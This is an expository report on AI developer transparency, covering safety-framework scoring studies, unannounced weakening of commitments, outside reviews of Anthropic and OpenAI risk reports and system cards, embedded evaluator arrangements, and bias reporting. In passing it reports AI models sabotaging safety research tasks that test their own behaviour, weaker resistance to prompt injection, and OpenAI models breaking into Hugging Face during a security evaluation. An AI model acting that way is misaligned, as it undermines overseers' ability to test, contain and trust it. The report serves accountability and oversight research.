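Safety frameworks bear more directly on release decisions than most of those 100 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria are drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who oversees the process. Each criterion gets a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

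Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues say the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the median does not measure the share of risk that a typical company controls. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer on every criterion. Each of those commitments already appears in some company's framework, so it would be hard for a company to argue that any one of them is impossible to make. It is less certain that a single company could carry them all out. Some of the best answers come from firms with less capable models, which may find it easier to make a strict promise because they don't expect to have to keep it soon.

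Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more on that criterion, and six scored 75% for explaining who decides and on what basis. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, mostly because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could verify. A reader of these frameworks can usually find out what procedure a release will go through but not what standard it has to meet. Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 had the same gap. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

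The ranking has two weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their promises. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. The evidence includes serious incidents, military work, whistleblower protections and scores on public safety tests. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or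 dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold.

This breadth makes the grades harder to check. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't determine how Anthropic's evidence led to a C+. Some indicators also have little to do with disclosure. For example, one information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still be entirely open about its releases.

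For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own reviewers do the grading, and the results differ slightly. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios more explicitly and left itself less discretion. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The difference matters little, because one percentage point is not meaningful on a scale that jumps from 25% to 50% to 75%, and both companies had updated their frameworks by the time the institute's reviewers saw them.

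### One company, four scores

The disagreement over xAI is much larger.

| Study | What the score measures | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures about data, model, release and use | 46 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments in the safety framework | 34% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' view of conduct and disclosure | C+ | D+ | F |
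| AI Transparency Atlas | Documentation found online, with extra weight on safety | About 80% | About 80% | About 80% |

The last row comes from *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which began with 100 model cards from Hugging Face. The cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so someone comparing the cards would first have to find the right section in each. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, and about 65% had something on safety tests, though often only a sentence or two.

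Mamirov and colleagues then built a program to score models' documentation. It searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models decide by majority vote whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The largest gaps were in safety. Tests for deception were worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

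Differences in method help to explain why xAI scored 14 in one study and about 80 in another. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3 and compiled their report on it in May and June 2025, before xAI published its model card for Grok 4. Mamirov and colleagues could draw on the later Grok 4.1 documents. They also give 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks, about which xAI had by then written a good deal. A third of the transparency index, by contrast, covers data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI had disclosed almost nothing. The Atlas also gives marks for detail, so a thorough account of a weak test can earn full marks.

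Automation may add its own errors. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, on average, the agent found useful information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that the team had found on eight. Experts also had to remove material that only looked relevant. Three language models voting on a search result might all make the same mistake. The 80% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that xAI has published something on most safety topics, but it does not reliably show that a regulator would be satisfied with it.

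### Measuring what a revision leaves unsaid

A company can change its promises between editions of these studies. State laws and the European Code require it to explain such changes, but even a long explanation can leave readers unaware of much of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. It collected 43 versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions.

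A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to one is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- its scope, as when Meta narrowed its framework in March 2025 to models that exceed the current frontier, leaving out those that merely match it;
- a threshold or trigger, as when Google removed "e.g. 2x" from its description of how much AI would have to speed up AI research;
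- who takes part, as when xAI no longer promised that outsiders would test its safeguards;
- the strength of the obligation, as when Google's safety cases went from "will be updated" to "may be updated";
- what the company will disclose, for example full results or only a summary;
- the consequence of a result, as when Meta's response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

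Rewording that keeps the same strength does not count, and neither does changing an example. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" does count, because such a list commits the company to covering every item on it.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. Meta's change log included the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change was announced. Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Its change log listed "adjusting the update cadence" but did not indicate that the discussions would become less frequent, so that change was only partly announced. OpenAI replaced its promise to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the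 twelve items in its change log covered this, so that change was silent.

If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number that are silent, there are two rates:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a vague hint as no announcement, and the lenient rate treats it as enough.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

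The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Of the 86 material changes, the company announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27.

strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 ≈ 0.67

lenient rate = 27 / 86 ≈ 0.31

The 28 changes Anthropic announced included the most important one, the end of its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic only partly announced a change to the trigger for a full assessment. Version 2.2 required an assessment when a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of Risk Reports every three to six months but did not say that it had removed the fourfold trigger. The unannounced changes included dropping a promise to keep a list of further abilities that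 might need stronger safeguards and moving commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

These gaps remained even though Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words. Stelling and colleagues even cite version 3.0 as proof that a company can change its framework openly, because Anthropic explained its reasons so fully. Their praise is compatible with Zhu's figures, because a reader of the announcement would have understood very well why Anthropic no longer promised to pause, but would have missed or only half noticed two thirds of all the changes, including that one.

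Smaller revisions can be clearer. For version 3.1, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu found five material changes, all visible in the redline. The two written summaries omitted one of these changes and mentioned another without indicating its direction.

### Results across the companies

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict rate and 30% on the lenient one. Zhu left out the 88 changes in xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of the four. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. In one of the omitted changes, made in June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical criterion for release, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK test, with a general test of whether each risk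 is acceptable.

Long accounts were not much better than short ones, and the number of separate items in an account seemed to matter more than its length. Accounts that listed changes did slightly better than those in continuous prose, with a strict rate of 61% compared with 70%, but with only eight revisions this difference could easily be chance. The strict rate was no lower after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five afterwards, though these are too few to show that the law had no effect.

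Companies also weakened their commitments more often than they strengthened them. Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and in 75% of them the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes, which gives a fairer picture of how the frameworks are changing overall. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. The study also counts a change as weakening if it strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

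On the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient rate, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to leave out a weakening and a strengthening altogether, but when they did mention a change, they tended to describe weakenings more vaguely. When Google dropped its "2x" figure, for instance, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. This may not be deliberate, since staff who are proud of a new safeguard will naturally describe it in more detail. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the test treats every change as independent, although dozens come from the same revision and the same people, and some revisions contain only two or four strengthenings.

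The coding is a larger worry. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and was the only human to apply them. Anthropic's Claude models checked the classifications, even though Anthropic's policy was part of the material. On a sample testing the hardest choice, whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, two of these models agreed with Zhu at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. After earlier checks, Zhu reconsidered 249 classifications, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, but it still depends on how finely one divides a document into promises. When counted by section, 49% of the changed sections were silent.

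These rates also have no baseline from other industries. Airlines may revise their safety manuals, or banks their risk policies, with just as little explanation. The two-thirds rate shows that readers cannot rely on a company's summary, but it does not show that AI companies are unusually evasive.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company can satisfy the existing rules, which ask for a justification or a changelog, with a general phrase such as Microsoft's. Under the proposed duty, three of the changes above might appear like this:

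| Commitment | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's discussion of improvements to its framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker |
| Meta's response to a high-risk model | Do not release it | Release it only if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Weaker |
| Google's threshold for AI research | Progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Weaker, because less exact |

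Such a list would take little work for most revisions. Even for Anthropic's version 3.0, it would have had 86 rows, a small addition to a 14,000-word explanation. However, the developer would decide which changes were material and in which direction they went, so it could omit an awkward change or call a mixed one an improvement. But readers could compare the list with the two versions and point out a missing row, which is much easier than proving that a general summary was misleading.

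A redline would satisfy only part of the duty, because it shows edits without identifying which ones matter. Zhu, by contrast, suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. For two of the five changes in version 3.1, Anthropic published nothing that showed the direction of the change. Requiring a redline as well as a list would take almost no extra work and would make omissions easy to find.

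Companies would also have to keep old versions online. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions since December 2025, but the company had taken down the three earlier texts by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check the changelog against them. Companies also sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, including the one in which Meta narrowed the scope of its framework.

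The list would be especially useful to auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual check on whether large developers have followed their frameworks. An auditor who sees only the current text will treat any weakened commitments as the normal standard, and may report full compliance with a promise that used to be much stronger. In Europe, the AI Office already receives each update, so it could compare versions without a new law.

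A company that must publicly record every retreat has a reason to promise less in the first place, and this drawback is harder to judge. Even so, a modest promise that readers can follow from year to year is probably more useful to them than an ambitious one that the company weakens without notice.

### From documents to conduct

A company can ignore its own framework even when the framework is specific and scores well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also take precautions that it never writes down. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. Wan and colleagues give a point for disclosing a risk threshold even if the company has never delayed a model because of it.

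Changes in a safety policy's wording are also a poor guide to how well it protects people. When Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger, it weakened a commitment by Zhu's definition, but Risk Reports every three to six months would be at least as frequent as the old six-month rule required. The reports could still be less thorough than the old assessments. Judging which arrangement protected people better would require knowing how Anthropic had carried out both kinds of assessment.

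High scores would be evidence of safety if the companies that earned them went on to cause less harm. So far there are too few companies and publicly known incidents to test this, but the most prominent case is discouraging. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation that the company had not adequately contained.

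## What outside reviewers have found

A scoring study can show what a company has published, but not whether it left out something important. Some outside reviewers examine a single published document in depth and check whether its evidence supports its claims. This requires no permission, and anyone can repeat it. Other reviewers work with a company's internal data and staff at its invitation. They can find out what the company left out, but the company decides what they see and may remove parts of what they write.

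### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, sets out a method for reviewers who have only the document. They score a safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as the threat, the test evidence and the safeguards. If category *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the claim scores *rᵢ* in it, the total is

score = Σ *wᵢ* × *rᵢ* / 4

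The category weights add up to 100. The largest, 18, goes to safeguards and residual risk, where Samadi thinks many public safety claims fail. OpenAI's promise to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases scored 2 in that category, earning 9 of the 18 points. Reviewers then state separately how much confidence the evidence deserves, and confidence is low if a claim depends mainly on redacted or unspecified material. A well-organised card can therefore score highly and still deserve little confidence, and neither the score nor the confidence rating shows whether the model is safe.

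Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while a US government order had both models offline. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how open and checkable the reporting was, but did not test the models.

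Outside reviewers concluded that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its results. Several of the best benchmark scores depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, its proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. An outsider who got a lower score would not know whether Anthropic's figure was wrong or the test was different.

Simula also concluded that the card understates how much safety had declined in some respects. The UK government's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (hidden instructions, for example in a web page, that redirect a model) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic included all of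 this in the card, but under a reassuring headline, and Simula considers this the clearest case of the model being presented as better than the evidence shows. The sevenfold figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a rise from 0.1% of tasks to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

Two criticisms were specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores too high. It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This makes outside testing harder, because a tester who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the safeguard or a lack of ability caused it.

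The researchers found similar problems across the industry. OpenAI and Google also reported results that outsiders could not reproduce, and OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety. But Anthropic disclosed more than either company about contamination and how its models compared with competitors'. Simula's summary includes no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic's corrections to the card two days after launch did not address these criticisms.

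The reviewers could point out the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published it. Comparing public documents would not have revealed it otherwise.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it agreed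 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that anticipated the company's planned changes, so readers could still see the original problems after Anthropic revised the text. METR also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

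Six months later, the main issue was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

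The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one, so readers needed to know how close the company was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered the discrepancy.

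On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measurement came from Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

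The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

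### What readers can learn from a redacted finding

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks. This analysis matters a great deal for any forecast because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration.

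METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This keeps readers from assuming that the published evidence is all the evidence. In its earlier pilot with four companies, METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This time it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A lawmaker could use the table to decide which evidence to request. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

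METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were close to 1.3 or 3. That range is slightly wider than the index's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the hidden evidence does not seem to have narrowed the uncertainty much. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is therefore little reason to think Anthropic is hiding a decisive figure.

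Beyond that, a redacted finding is worth about as much as the reviewer's judgement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research, and that METR would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. METR's report should raise the reader's estimate to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the reader thinks METR would report an acceleration half the time regardless of the facts, the estimate should stay at 50%. But Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

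### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "embedded" evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies signed a White House accord on outside evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so the company would let evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR staff can publish without a veto from Anthropic.

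Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under the old terms. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail.

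| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people in Anthropic's offices | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, including the limits on its work | Yes, except results about internal-only models |
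| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The companies' redaction rules look similar, but how a company applies them matters more than their wording. Anthropic gave METR the broadest access and then redacted most of METR's key evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because the public knows least about a model while only its developer has it. METR faced no such ban at Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Transluce will be able to examine at least one internal-only OpenAI model but can tell the public nothing about the results until OpenAI releases the model, and perhaps not even then. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee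 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will at least reach people who oversee management.

Delays can also make a finding less useful. OpenAI may reasonably want time to fix a flaw before a report describes it. But the company released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart, so even a short delay could mean a warning is published after the launch it concerned.

Money is less of a problem in these arrangements than one might expect. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Transluce and its staff also accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

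OpenAI has given less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access announced in September, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

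Reviewers at OpenAI can at least tell the public about these limits. Transluce will report which access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, the kind of information audit cards are meant to record. Apollo has already used its right to describe its conditions. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Because Apollo disclosed this, readers will know not to be reassured if the pilot ends without a finding.

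All of this concerns safety. OpenAI says its four agreements cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so an assessor could complete its work without checking whether a model treats women and men alike. Outside checks for such bias come mainly from audits of particular uses, such as hiring.

### Whether invited reviewers are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under review, would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, but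 most of the argument still applies under them.

The objection about size is that two and a half people spent eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person, studying one question at one of the largest AI companies. Those people could not also have checked whether the company follows its safety framework in every release.

AI companies do not pay METR for these assessments, but METR still depends on them. METR says on its website that companies provide access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. If they stopped, METR could no longer do much of its most distinctive work. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard much more clearly than the operational part.

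Other evaluators depend on the companies more directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a further reason not to alarm its customers. Anthropic's openness about the arrangement is welcome, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

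METR's record is the best reply to these worries. It said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate and that the company's August report made the acceleration sound smaller than the private version did. A reviewer concerned only with protecting its access would probably have kept quiet about both. An outsider could only have made the second criticism after seeing private documents, which Anthropic probably would not have shown to a hostile stranger. However, METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was low, and its independence would face a harder test if it found that a valuable model should not be sold.

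Independence would not solve every problem either. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, who wrote the study of release stages and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also describes doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Simula's criticism of Anthropic's benchmarks applies here too, because no outsider can repeat an analysis of redacted data. After a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to manipulate the process.

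For now, only invited reviewers can see most of the evidence, because companies decide whom to invite. Governments could change that. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the auditors will have a legal right to see the materials they reasonably need, although developers will still choose and pay them. A government could also fund reviewers through a levy on all developers and have a regulator assign them. These reviewers would still have to protect secrets, and the public would still read redacted reports, but a company could no longer end a review by withdrawing its invitation.

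## What developers record about bias and its mitigation

Because the invited assessors concentrate on safety, the public mostly depends on developers for information about bias before a release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much developers provide. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published with new models between 2018 and September 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after a release, mostly from outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models.

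### Scores for 186 release reports

Reuel and colleagues scored each report on seven subjects. Two are kinds of bias, stereotyped or demeaning portrayal and unequal performance, but political slant is not included. The other five are sensitive content, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

The scores run from 0 to 3. For a test of gender stereotypes, they might look like this:

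| Score | What the report contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No test, or only a general remark | "We care about fairness" |
| 1 | A vague mention of testing | "We check our models for gender bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model scores 91% on a stereotype benchmark" |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the questions, settings, groups compared and limits of the test |

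Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time. The scale measures detail and not quality. Some of the researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

Across all seven subjects, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. This comparison makes developers look worse than they are, because a developer gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, while outsiders seem to get scores only for the subjects they chose to test. For example, the data contain no outside scores for moderators' working conditions, but a developer that left out that subject would get a zero. The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after release, because companies' release reports alone averaged 0.56.

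The results for stereotypes show that the gap comes mainly from reports that contain nothing useful on the subject. Of the 186 release reports, 125 (two thirds) scored zero. The other 61 averaged about 2.1, according to the quarterly figures, while outsiders' tests averaged 2.8 for both Anthropic's and Google's models. Developers that report on stereotypes therefore usually give a concrete result, but with less detail than an outsider would.

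Developers differ widely:

| Developer | Releases | Stereotypes | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| IBM | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mistral and Alibaba published almost nothing about stereotypes but a fair amount about unequal performance. One likely reason is that comparing a model's performance across languages counts towards the second subject, and a company that sells in many languages has commercial reasons to make that comparison. IBM did poorly on both subjects despite earning the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since a company can score highly by being open about other things, such as its data and energy use.

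Some results are also published too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and the model's fairness results became available a year and a half later. Reuel and colleagues found that late reports tend to be more thorough than those published at launch, but by then many customers have already built products on the model.

### Whether reporting on bias declined

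Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. Their quarterly averages for stereotypes seem at first to support this, falling from 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. But the first figure comes from only four models, and in the next quarter the average jumped to 1.09. Grouping the quarters gives a steadier picture:

| Period of release | Models | Average score for stereotypes |
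|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to June 2024 | 71 | 0.89 |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 77 | 0.36 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

Reporting became much thinner for a year, and one or two bad reports could not explain the drop across 77 models. It is unclear whether reporting then recovered, because the average of 1.09 covers only eleven models. Four reports with full marks and seven with zero would produce that average. If one of those four developers had waited until October, the average would have been 0.90.

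The mix of companies also affects the averages. A quarter in which Google releases several models will tend to score higher than one in which Alibaba does, even if neither company changes its habits. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem and provides the best evidence of decline. Meta described its bias tests well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Several large developers therefore reported less than they once had, but the data, which end more than a year ago, do not show a steady decline across the industry.

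### What ten interviews can explain

In the interviews, held in September and October 2025, participants gave three explanations for limited reporting on bias. The first is that bias is hard to measure. A university researcher said that it depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. Many bias tests exist, so the researcher probably meant that none suits every context.

The second explanation is that companies put other work first. Someone who works on model design at a company said bias gets reasonable consideration but is "not a priority right now". The same person said companies often run social impact evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The university researcher said companies worry more about toxic output, which can embarrass them publicly, than about bias or unequal performance.

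The third explanation is political. Citing the current political climate, the model designer described bias as "something we downplay".

This last remark is striking, but it comes from one person. The study describes its ten interviewees as representatives of model developers, but only five worked at companies. Two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation, and seven of the ten were in the United States. If the five company interviewees were a random sample of people in such jobs, and one in ten such people would admit that their employer downplays bias, there would be a 41% chance of finding at least one among the five (1 − 0.9⁵). If half would admit it, the chance would be 97%, so a single admission is compatible with the practice being either rare or very common.

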